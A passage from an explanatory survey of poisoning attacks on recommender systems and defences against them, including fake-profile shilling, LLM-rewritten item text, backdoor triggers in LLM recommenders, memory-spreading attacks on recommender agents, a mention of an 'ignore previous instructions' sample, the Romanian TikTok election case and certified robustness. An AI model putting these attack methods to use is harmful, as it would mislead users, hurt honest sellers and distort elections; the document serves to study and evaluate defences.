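Suppose the last item shown beside a popular product has 40 joint visits with that product, and the item the attacker wants to promote has 12. Without a correction for popularity, 29 fake joint visits bring the attacker's item to 41 and put it ahead. With the correction, the fake visits also make the attacker's item more popular, which slightly offsets its gain in similarity. If each item started with 500 visits in total, the attacker needs 30 fake visits under Amazon's formula and 31 under YouTube's.

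Other systems learn a vector for each user and each item. In matrix factorisation, the predicted rating is the inner product of the two:

$$\hat r_{ui}=p_u\cdot q_i$$

Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit the known ratings as well as possible. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1), a film with the vector (4, 1) gets a predicted rating of 3.7, and one with the vector (1, 4) gets 1.3. Deep-learning recommenders use more complicated calculations but learn from the same kind of data.

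Many newer recommender systems read text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recommenders in which a language model picks the items from those in which it only supplies information to a conventional model. It lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the systems already in commercial use. A language model that picks items typically receives an instruction and the user's history as text, and may also read item descriptions. Sellers usually write these, so they control part of what the model reads.

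### Fake profiles made by hand

A fake profile is an account whose ratings, clicks or purchases someone has invented to influence the recommender. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25 to 100 fake profiles to a dataset of 7,463 users and 3,404 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Each fake profile gave the top rating to 22 target films and rated every other film at random, either around the overall average or around that film's own average. The attacker could not see individual ratings but needed these averages, which many sites publish.

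One study tested two algorithms, one that recommends what similar users liked and one that recommends items similar to those a user already likes. It measured the average number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 results. Adding 100 fake users, or 1.3% of the user base, raised this number by 1,918% under the user-based algorithm, from 0.57 to about 11.5. Under the item-based algorithm, the largest increase was 229%, from 0.24 to about 0.8.

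The choice of algorithm therefore mattered far more than the number of fake users, since even 25 of them raised the first figure to about 7.9. The average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 on a five-point scale, so a routine accuracy check might not have revealed the attack. However, the fake users would have stood out because each had rated every film on the site.

### Optimised profiles and why retraining matters

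An attacker can also calculate which ratings would help the target item most. In matrix factorisation, an item's vector depends on everyone who rated it, so a fake user can shift the vector in a chosen direction. Suppose each vector has one number and ratings run from −2 to 2. Four genuine users, each with the vector 1, have rated the target 0, so its vector is 0. If a fake user with the vector 1 rates it 2, the target's vector becomes 0.4, and so does the predicted rating for the genuine users. If the fake user's vector were −1, the same rating would lower the prediction to −0.4.

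The attacker cannot set the fake user's vector directly, because the model learns it from the rest of the fake profile. Every rating in the profile matters, but only through training. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, express this with the chain rule. If $\hat X$ is the fake data, $\theta^*$ the model after training on it and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's loss, then

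$$\nabla_{\hat X}L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the fake data with the model held fixed. In matrix factorisation it is zero, because a genuine user's prediction $p_u\cdot q_i$ contains no fake rating. An attacker who ignores retraining therefore has no gradient to follow. Trying every possible set of profiles is infeasible, because 50 fake accounts that each click or ignore 1,000 items allow $2^{50{,}000}$ combinations.

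Tang and colleagues instead train a surrogate model on the genuine and fake data, backpropagate the attacker's loss through the training steps to adjust the fake profiles, and train again. The attacker needs some or all of the training data but not the target model. Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of time and memory, so they also propose two approximations that need less.

In 2016, Li and colleagues partly accounted for the second term by estimating how item vectors respond to fake ratings, although they treated genuine users' vectors as fixed. Tang and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that existing work had ignored the term completely. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, and who could add a limited number of fake users, each rating a limited number of items.

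Li and colleagues also tried to make the fake users look normal. If $\xi_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of item $j$'s genuine ratings, they drew fake ratings $\hat x_{vj}$ from a distribution that favours high values of

$$\beta R(\hat X)-\sum_{v,j}\frac{(\hat x_{vj}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

where $R$ measures the attacker's success and $\beta$ sets how much success counts compared with looking normal. They tested the attack on 20 million MovieLens ratings and measured the average predicted rating of one chosen film. Both the plain and the disguised version raised it more than random fake profiles did, but the results appear only in graphs for different shares of fake users. A statistical test could tell which films the plain version's fake users had rated from those that genuine users rate, but it could not do so for the disguised version. Passing one such test does not mean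 that a purpose-built detector would miss the accounts.

Raising an item's predicted rating helps an attacker only if the item then appears on users' recommendation lists. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) therefore proposed the first attack on matrix-factorisation systems that recommend a short list of top items. The attack includes a way to identify the users with the most influence on a given item. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* later extended fake-profile attacks to neural-network recommenders.

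### Fake visits on live websites

The experiments described so far used recorded data. Yang and colleagues tested fake co-visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They aimed to get a target item onto the lists beside many other items, which they call anchors. An attacker with a limited number of fake visits has to choose the anchors well:

$$\max_{a}\sum_j a_j\,p_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j a_j\,m_j\le m,\quad a_j\in\{0,1\}$$

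Here $p_j$ is the chance that a random visit to the site goes to anchor $j$, $m_j$ is the number of fake visits needed to get onto its list, $m$ is the total available, and $a_j$ is 1 for each anchor the attacker uses. Suppose the attacker can make 60 fake visits. One anchor gets 1,500 genuine visits a day and needs all 60 fake ones. A second gets 1,000 and needs 29, and a third gets 800 and needs 30. The attacker does better with the second and third, which together get 1,800 genuine visits.

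YouTube showed each video's view count, but on the other sites the researchers could see only the recommendation lists and had to estimate popularity from features such as the number of reviews. In a simulation, an attacker who saw only the lists was still almost a third as effective as one who knew all the visit counts.

On YouTube, the researchers made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours from a single computer. After three weeks, each of 20 target videos appeared beside more than 200 others on average, which together had more than 600,000 views. The attack succeeded on over half of the chosen anchors. Its effect was smaller on Yelp, where a target appeared beside just over 20 restaurants on average, and on LinkedIn, where a target gained about 15 appearances.

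These are the strongest results for a real product in this section, but they are old, and the websites may have changed. The YouTube tests used only anchors with 500 to 10,000 views, so they do not show that the attack would work beside very popular videos. The researchers also counted appearances in lists, not clicks or sales.

### Promoting an item through another one

On a large platform, even 1% of users means thousands of fake accounts. *IndirectAD* tries to reduce this number by promoting the target through a trigger item, one that is easier to recommend. The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the platform's data. For each candidate, the attacker runs one round of optimisation and picks the item whose loss falls most. The fake profiles then contain both items, so that the recommender learns to associate them. The search, which takes retraining into account, minimises

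$$\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5, so it promotes both items equally.

In data on Amazon book buyers, ten fake accounts (0.1% of users) put the target item in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the users the attacker wanted to reach. Five accounts did so for 0.38%. The share was zero without an attack and also zero under Tang and colleagues' method. The published percentages fit 12 successes with ten accounts and 4 with five, among 1,050 users. Very few accounts can therefore have some effect, but the result doesn't show that they can reach a large audience.

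The results on MovieLens are less convincing. With one fake account among about 3,000 users, a model's figure rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But without an attack, the same model scored 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in the other, so random variation could explain the whole increase.

| Attack | Fake accounts or visits | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, 2004 | 100 accounts, 1.3% of users | Target films in a user's top 40, out of 22 | 0.57 to about 11.5 (user-based); 0.24 to about 0.8 (item-based) |
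| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Several shares, shown in graphs | Predicted rating of one film | Larger rise than with random profiles |
| Yang and colleagues, 2017 | About 2,400 visits per 12 hours on YouTube | Videos beside which a target appears | More than 200 per target |
| *IndirectAD*, 2025 | 10 accounts, 0.1% of users | Share of intended users with the book in their top 20 | 0% to 1.14% |

The papers use measures of success that differ too much to show whether attacks have become stronger over time. The change in what an attacker needs to know is clearer. Li and colleagues' attack requires the attacker to know everything, while *IndirectAD* requires only part of the data.

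### Rewritten text and poisoned images

Fake clicks alone have less effect on recommenders that judge items by their content. An attacker can instead rewrite an item's description to resemble those of popular items. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, criticise earlier attacks of this kind for assuming access to the model or its prompt. Their attacker sees neither and works in four steps:

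1. A language model looks at some users' histories and guesses what instruction the recommender might have received. It combines and varies the best guesses until they stop improving.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate with the best guess, using known histories and the target's answers to a limited number of queries.
3. A language model rewrites the item's text to imitate the keywords, structure and tone of popular titles, while staying close to the original meaning.
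4. The surrogate helps to generate plausible histories for fake accounts that include the item.

Zhao and colleagues report that this raised the exposure of unpopular items more than competing attacks did. Keeping the prompt secret therefore offers limited protection, because the attacker only needs an instruction that produces similar recommendations.

Some recommenders also look at pictures. If an attacker alters only the text, the unaltered picture can keep the model's interpretation close to the truth, and the reverse also holds. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, alter both together. They average the representations of popular items in the same category to get a destination $z^*$, then change the target's text $t$ and image $v$ to minimise

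$$1-\cos(\phi(t,v),z^*)$$

where $\phi$ is a publicly available model that represents text and image jointly. The attack finds the words and image patches that most affect this representation, changes them in turn and repeats the search. The recommender later trains on the altered material.

On four datasets, the target appeared in the top 20 for 73% of genuine users on average, 52 percentage points more than with the strongest competing attack. The attacker knew which public models the recommender was built on but not its parameters. The published method adjusts the numbers that a model computes from image patches, whereas a real attacker would have to upload a picture that produces those numbers, which may be harder.

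### Recommender agents that learn from one another

In some experimental systems, a language model acts as an agent for each user and each item. Every agent keeps a memory in ordinary words, such as a note that a user likes quiet jazz. After a user interacts with an item, the language model rewrites both memories. The item's new memory then influences the next user who encounters that item, so a false claim can spread to people who never interacted with the attacker.

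*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou et al., 2026) measured this spread in a simulation with 100 genuine users. The researchers planted a claim containing four rare phrases in the memory of one extra user, let that user take part in one round, then removed it. By the fifth round, one of the phrases had appeared in the memory of 38% of genuine users, compared with 2% in a simulation without the planted claim. The claim reached 33.6% of users who had an item in common with the planted user, but only 6.7% of those more than two steps away.

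A real attacker could not write into a memory like this. In the attack itself, a merchant can only edit the target product's description and control fake users numbering 5% of the genuine ones, each making up to six interactions. The merchant can see public product pages and the recommendations shown to the fake users. The merchant rewrites the description using the reasons people like popular products, and the fake users move from those products to the target in plausible steps.

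On average, the target reached the top 20 for 38.4% of genuine users, compared with 19.9% for the strongest competing attack. However, each user's list had only 100 candidates, so a random order would put any given candidate in the top 20 for 20% of users. On a real platform with many thousands of products, the attacker would first have to get the target onto the list of candidates.

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied an AI agent that runs a person's social media account. On their simulated platform, the score of a post $p$ for a user $u$ is

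$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\times\left(1+\text{average similarity of }p\text{ to recently liked posts}\right)$$

The attacker knows the user's profile and adds a chain of posts all at once. The first posts closely match the profile, and later ones match it less and less. Once the agent likes some of them, similar posts get a higher score. For example, an ordinary post with a profile similarity of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.5 to liked posts scores 1.20. A planted post with values of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 1.33, although it suits the user less.

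The attack got planted posts into the feed even when they matched the profile too poorly to appear otherwise. But it used 200 planted posts among about 2,000 ordinary ones, a far larger share than an attacker could supply on a major platform. The simulation also left out the age of posts and other users' reactions.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Some users' histories; answers to a few queries | The item's text; fake accounts' histories |
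| Guan and colleagues | Public base models; lists of popular items | Text, images and histories from controlled accounts |
| Hao and colleagues | Public pages; recommendations to the attacker's accounts | The item's description; fake accounts' interactions |
| Xing and colleagues | One user's profile | Posts, added once |

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president published declassified notes from the security services. The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. The service also reported that one TikTok user had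 paid about $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu.

Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the abuse of social media algorithms, among other reasons. Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing.

The official documents establish much less about TikTok's recommender than about the campaign. They describe suspicious accounts and payments but do not show how many recommendations the network caused. The notes are intelligence assessments, and the government did not publish most of the underlying data. The court accepted that someone had exploited the algorithms, but it relied on the notes and did not test the recommender. Romania's defence council also alleged that TikTok had favoured Georgescu by failing to label his videos as political, which TikTok denied. The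 notes suggested that a foreign state was involved but included no public proof.

TikTok had about nine million users in Romania, so 25,000 accounts would be roughly 0.3% of them. That is a larger share than in the *IndirectAD* experiments, but TikTok uses a different system, so those experiments cannot show what happened there. Paid influencers and genuine supporters also helped to spread the videos. To separate their effect from that of the suspicious accounts, investigators would need TikTok's internal records and an estimate of what it would have recommended without those accounts.

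The European Commission may have access to such records. On 5 December 2024, it ordered TikTok to preserve information about how its recommender works and how the company deals with coordinated manipulation. On 17 December, it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The investigation covers whether coordinated or automated accounts manipulated the recommender, and TikTok's rules on political advertising and paid political content.

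Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision. By early 2026, the Commission had not announced preliminary findings on the election risks. If it finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can instead accept binding commitments from the company.

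## How well do defences for recommender systems hold up?

Defences for recommender systems block most of the attacks in their designers' tests, often with little loss of recommendation quality. But the attackers in those tests almost never knew the defence. Some defences look for fake profiles, others make the recommender less sensitive to suspect data, and others screen the text that sellers write about their items.

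### Detecting fake profiles

A simple detector describes each account with a few statistics, such as how many items it has rated, how quickly, and how often it gave the highest or lowest rating. It then flags accounts that differ from the rest. It would flag Lam and Riedl's fake users, who had rated every film. An operator with known examples of fake accounts can train a classifier on the same statistics. Without examples, the operator can use clustering to find groups of accounts that behave unusually alike.

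Other detectors use the links between users and items. "Catch the Black Sheep", a method tested in *IndirectAD*, starts with a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion along these links. An account that rated the same obscure products as several suspicious accounts can get a high suspicion score even if its own statistics look normal.

Fake accounts are usually rare, so a detector with a low false positive rate, the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flags, can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of genuine accounts. It flags 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are fake, $r$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged accounts that are really fake is

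$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 8\%$$

In a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, 99% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be fake. On this platform, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for even half of the flagged accounts to be fake.

### Training with less trust in the data

Instead of banning suspicious accounts, an operator can keep them and give their data less weight, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, examine a recommender of this kind called GraphRfi. It estimates the probability $P_u$ that user $u$ is genuine and minimises

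$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}}P_u\,(\hat r_{uv}-r_{uv})^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of known ratings, $r_{uv}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $v$, and $\hat r_{uv}$ is the prediction. In the earlier example of a recommender that predicts an item's average rating, five fake ratings raised the prediction from 3.0 to 3.4. If each has a weight of 0.1, it rises only to 3.05.

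A different kind of robust training leaves the users' weights alone and prepares the model for small shifts in its user and item vectors. Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as adversarial personalised ranking (APR). The ordinary ranking loss $L$ is low when the model scores the items a user chose above those the user did not choose. APR adds the loss after the most harmful small change $\Delta$ to the model's parameters $\Theta$:

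$$\min_\Theta\left[L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)\right]$$

Suppose a user's vector has length 1, a film the user liked scores 2.0 and another film scores 1.9. If each film's vector shifts by 0.1 in the worst direction, the scores become 1.9 and 2.0, and the order reverses. Adversarial personalised ranking (APR) penalises such narrow gaps, so training widens them.

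Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, object that APR prepares the model for an attacker who wants to make recommendations worse in general. A dishonest seller wants to promote one product and has no reason to damage the rest. Their own defence, LoRec, is for recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. It reduces the weight of suspicious users in four steps:

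1. The language model Llama 2 receives a list of the items a user has chosen and a request to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. The software turns the answer into a vector.
2. A second network computes another vector from the recommender's own data on that user. Training makes the two vectors similar and teaches the network to tell known fake profiles from the platform's users.
3. The network gives each user a suspicion score. Users with above-average scores lose one point, and the others share the points lost.
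4. The recommender trains with weights based on these points, and the scoring repeats.

The repetition protects genuine users from occasional mistakes. If 20% of users score above average in each round, each of them is flagged and loses one point, while every other user gains 0.25. A genuine user flagged in one round out of ten therefore gains 0.125 points per round on average, while a fake user flagged in half the rounds loses 0.375.

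Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec on Amazon reviews of games and of art supplies, and on MIND, a dataset of news readers. Fake users made up 1% of all users and promoted five items that had not appeared in any genuine user's top 50. The table shows the average share of genuine users who then had a promoted item in their top 50. In the bandwagon attack, fake users choose popular items along with the promoted one. The optimised attack comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*.

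| Dataset and attack | No defence | APR | GraphRfi | Language model alone | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, bandwagon | 0.904% | 0.756% | 0.895% | 0.235% | 0.105% |
| Games, optimised | 0.458% | 0.449% | 0.506% | 0.319% | 0.103% |
| Art supplies, bandwagon | 4.078% | 3.762% | 3.542% | 0.679% | 0.436% |
| Art supplies, optimised | 1.978% | 1.943% | 1.814% | 0.790% | 0.440% |
| News, bandwagon | 0.259% | 0.256% | 0.206% | 0.219% | 0.012% |
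| News, optimised | 0.099% | 0.082% | 0.123% | 0.051% | 0.004% |

LoRec had the best result in every row. The optimised attack is the harder test, because both LoRec and GraphRfi were trained on examples of bandwagon profiles. LoRec also did not reduce accuracy on the news data when there was no attack. The next article a user read was among the top ten recommendations in 11.33% of cases with LoRec and 11.29% without it, but 10.25% with APR.

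Even with LoRec, each promoted art product reached about 310 of 71,364 users, compared with none before the attack, and the attackers knew nothing about the recommender or LoRec. Zhang and colleagues prove that fake users lose weight over time, but the proof assumes that fake users look more suspicious on average than genuine ones. An attacker who knew the defence would try to make that assumption false, for example by running Llama 2 and choosing purchase histories that it classifies as normal.

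### Screening item text

A recommender based on a language model can also learn a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular text activates. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, added short triggers such as "5v" to some item titles and created fake users who chose those items. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the recommender picked an item with the trigger in at least 95.7% of tests.

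Their defence, P-Scanner, is a language model trained to recognise titles that contain out-of-place text. It removes those items before the recommender makes its choice. A second language model generates triggers for the training, and the two models train in turn, so the second gets better at producing triggers that the scanner misses. The table gives results for a trigger of a few characters at the end of a title. Correct recommendations are counted in a test without triggers, and a recommendation is correct if the system's single suggestion was the item the user chose next.

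| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, P-Scanner | Correct, no defence | Correct, P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 99.2% | 0% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| MovieLens (films) | 95.7% | 0% | 47.4% | 42.1% |
| Steam (games) | 99.5% | 0% | 43.9% | 41.8% |

The strongest alternative to P-Scanner, rewriting every title, cut attack success to between 2% and 5% but left only 27% to 33% of recommendations correct. P-Scanner is clearly better, although how much accuracy it loses is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 122 cases for LastFM and 95 for MovieLens, so P-Scanner's loss on LastFM is about eleven correct recommendations.

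The test triggers were not adapted to evade P-Scanner, and they may have been too easy to show whether its adversarial training helps. A version of P-Scanner trained only on randomly chosen triggers also reduced attack success to zero on all three datasets when the test triggers were at random positions in the title.

Sellers can also promote an item with fluent text that has no odd characters. In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe RewriteDetection, which splits an item's text in two and uses a language model to judge whether someone has maliciously rewritten part of it.

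*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) presents a detector of manipulated text that revises its own rules. During training, a language model sees pairs of genuine and manipulated texts and tries to pick the manipulated one. After every three mistakes, another model compares the texts and rewrites the detection rules. To judge a new text, GuardAgent applies the latest rules and looks up the three most similar past examples.

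The researchers used titles of musical instruments on Amazon and names of businesses on Yelp. Six attacks introduced typos or stray punctuation, replaced words with similar ones, added praise, or had ChatGPT rewrite the whole text. The strongest alternative on Amazon was a language model that received similar examples but no evolving rules.

| Dataset | Detector | Manipulated texts caught | Genuine texts flagged |
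|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Similar examples only | 79% | 5% |
| Amazon | GuardAgent | 88% | 3% |
| Yelp | Similar examples only | 65% | 4% |
| Yelp | GuardAgent | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent did worst against replaced words, since a synonym in a business name looks normal. It caught every example of a seventh attack that was not in its training data, but that attack was easy to spot. The published example contains long rows of exclamation marks and a command for the recommender to ignore its previous instructions.

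Half of the test texts were manipulated, a far higher share than on a real website. If 100 of 100,000 Amazon titles were manipulated, GuardAgent would catch 88 and also flag about 3,000 genuine titles. Yang and colleagues recommend human review before decisions with serious consequences. They did not measure how much worse recommendations would get if a platform removed the flagged items. GuardAgent can revise its rules only after someone tells it which texts were manipulated. In addition, none of the attackers had optimised their texts to evade it.

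### Attacks that take detection into account

Lai and colleagues attacked a defence, GraphRfi, with full knowledge of its algorithm and data. Their attack, MetaC, promoted items even with few fake accounts. GraphRfi is trained on accounts labelled fake or normal, and in practice some fake accounts are labelled normal. As training continued, it gave these accounts almost the same trust score as genuine ones, so their ratings counted nearly in full. MetaC's objective has no term for evading the detector, and an attack with one might do even better.

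Lai and colleagues then built a replacement, PDR, which treats the labels as uncertain and corrects them when the model predicts with high confidence that they are wrong. They report that PDR greatly reduces MetaC's effect, even when the operator has identified only 30% of the fake accounts. But MetaC does not account for the changing labels, so this was not an adaptive test of PDR.

The IndirectAD paper came closer to adapting an attack to a detector. Its attack promotes an item by linking it to a more appealing trigger item. The paper measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake account a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector Catch the Black Sheep scored at most 0.22, which means it usually gave fake accounts lower suspicion scores than genuine ones. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and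 get an AUC of at least 0.78.

They then tried a detector that looks for unusual pairs of items, the most obvious sign of the attack. They varied how many of ten fake accounts contained both the trigger and the promoted item.

| Attack | Accounts with both items | Users with the promoted item in their top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' earlier attack | – | 0.31% | 0.60 |
| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
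| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

Hiding the link made the attack about as hard to detect as the earlier one but reduced its effect by almost half. The AUC is imprecise because there were only ten fake accounts, and the attacker adjusted one setting instead of optimising the profiles against the detector.

An attacker can also watch for general signs of suspicion without knowing which detector the platform uses. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to coordinate a group of fake accounts. Some accounts promote the target item, some rate ordinary items, and some pause. The software checks each account for extreme ratings and overlap with the other fakes, and slows the campaign if the platform seems to ignore its actions.

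Five detectors had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.93 on three earlier attacks but only 0.29 to 0.35 on this attack. The F1 score combines the share of fake accounts caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and 1 is perfect. The detectors caught only 26% to 35% of the fake accounts, and the published figures imply that they also flagged more than half of the genuine users. Better camouflage does not explain why they flagged so many genuine users, so the way the researchers trained or set the detectors may also have lowered the scores.

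*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) found that its attack still worked after the operator excluded accounts that a detector had flagged as fake. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) uses an image-generation technique to create fake users and varies them to avoid detection.

Of the six defences described above (GraphRfi, APR, LoRec, PDR, P-Scanner and GuardAgent), only GraphRfi was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked, and it failed. None was tested against fake profiles or texts optimised to pass its own detector. The good results for the other five therefore show only how well they handle existing attacks.

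### Why adaptive tests are difficult

Each change to the fake data changes the trained recommender, and often the detector as well. MetaC also has to choose items and ratings, so with 100 fake accounts, 10,000 items and five possible ratings, it must adjust five million probabilities. Lai and colleagues reduce the computation by training the model for a few steps at a time and adding up the gradients. Computing resources can still limit such tests. Zhang and colleagues could run Tang and colleagues' attack only on the games data, because it ran out of memory on the other two datasets.

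Shortcuts can make some of this work much faster. Choosing IndirectAD's trigger from all 20,679 items took about 3.4 hours, while choosing from only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the attack's effect. The computation needed for retraining is therefore a poor reason not to try an adaptive attack at all.

Defences on commercial platforms are harder for outsiders to test because the platforms do not publish their detectors. The IndirectAD experiments left out registration limits, bot detection and other checks that a real attacker would have to pass. Experiments on a live website could mislead its customers and harm honest sellers.

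Public datasets are a poor test of these defences. The widely used MovieLens 1M has only 6,040 users, and its ratings date from 2000. In the IndirectAD tests, an attacker limited to 0.05% of users had only one fake account. Real datasets may also contain unlabelled fake users, which makes false alarms hard to measure. Wang and colleagues add that defences are hard to compare because researchers test them in so many different ways.

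### What platforms disclose

Platforms have data that researchers lack, but the figures they publish are mostly counts of removals. Amazon, for example, says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* notes that Amazon, Sony and eBay have all reported attacks on their recommenders.

A large number of removals shows that manipulation is common, but it does not show how well a defence works. A platform that removes nine million fake accounts has caught 90% of all the fakes if one million remain, but only half if nine million remain. The total can rise because the platform has improved its detector, because attackers have become more active, or because the detector flags more genuine users. The total also does not show how much the missed accounts changed anyone's recommendations.

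The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If these come only from reviews of flagged accounts, they show false alarms but not the fake accounts that were never flagged. A platform could estimate the share of fake accounts it misses by checking a random sample of accounts by hand, or by creating test accounts that imitate known attacks and counting how many its systems catch.

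## Can robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove robustness, but only for particular inputs and against attacks within stated limits. A certificate is a proof that a defended model $D$ gives the correct answer $y$ for every altered version $x'$ of an input $x$ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)$$

The permitted set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ might contain every image that differs from $x$ only inside one small square. The proof covers any attack that stays within this set, including adaptive attacks and attacks nobody has invented yet, but nothing outside it.

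Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is proved to stay correct under any attack within a set limit, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under those attacks. Checking this proof requires the correct label, which a car does not have when it meets a new sign. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the defence will hold in use, but does not show whether any single answer is right.

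### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any classifier. The defence makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that most of the copies get. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of copies with the most common label and $p_B$ the share with the runner-up, then no change smaller than

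$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula works because changing the image by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the shares cannot change much. At worst, $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The radius $R$ is the distance at which the two become equal. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

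$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image with 150,528 values, a change of 0.64 spread evenly alters each value by 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Shifting every value by 2/255, as in the first section's worked example, gives a distance of 3.0. A patch that covers 2% of the image and changes its values by 0.5 gives a distance of about 27, more than 40 times the certified radius, so this certificate is no use against stickers.

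More noise gives a larger certified radius only if the classifier still labels the noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 0.5.

The software estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows how to search for altered images whose wrong label is certified to stay the same within some radius. A large certified radius around a camera image therefore shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct.

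### Covering a patch with masks

For patches, a more useful limit is the area the attacker may change. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) blanks out parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For example, a patch 5 pixels wide and a spacing of 5 require masks at least 9 pixels wide.

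The defence then classifies the masked images:

1. It applies each mask separately. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask answers agree with the minority answer, it returns the minority answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

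If the classifier is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch within the limits can change the final answer. One of the first masks covers the patch and gives the correct answer, so unanimous answers must be correct. A wrong minority answer fails the second step, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. A correct minority answer passes the second step, because the first mask has removed the patch and every second mask leaves the answer correct. The defence therefore reaches the third step only when the majority is correct.

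PatchCleanser, used with a vision transformer (a modern type of image classifier), certified the following shares of ImageNet images. The result for two patches comes from a sample of 500 images.

| Permitted patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

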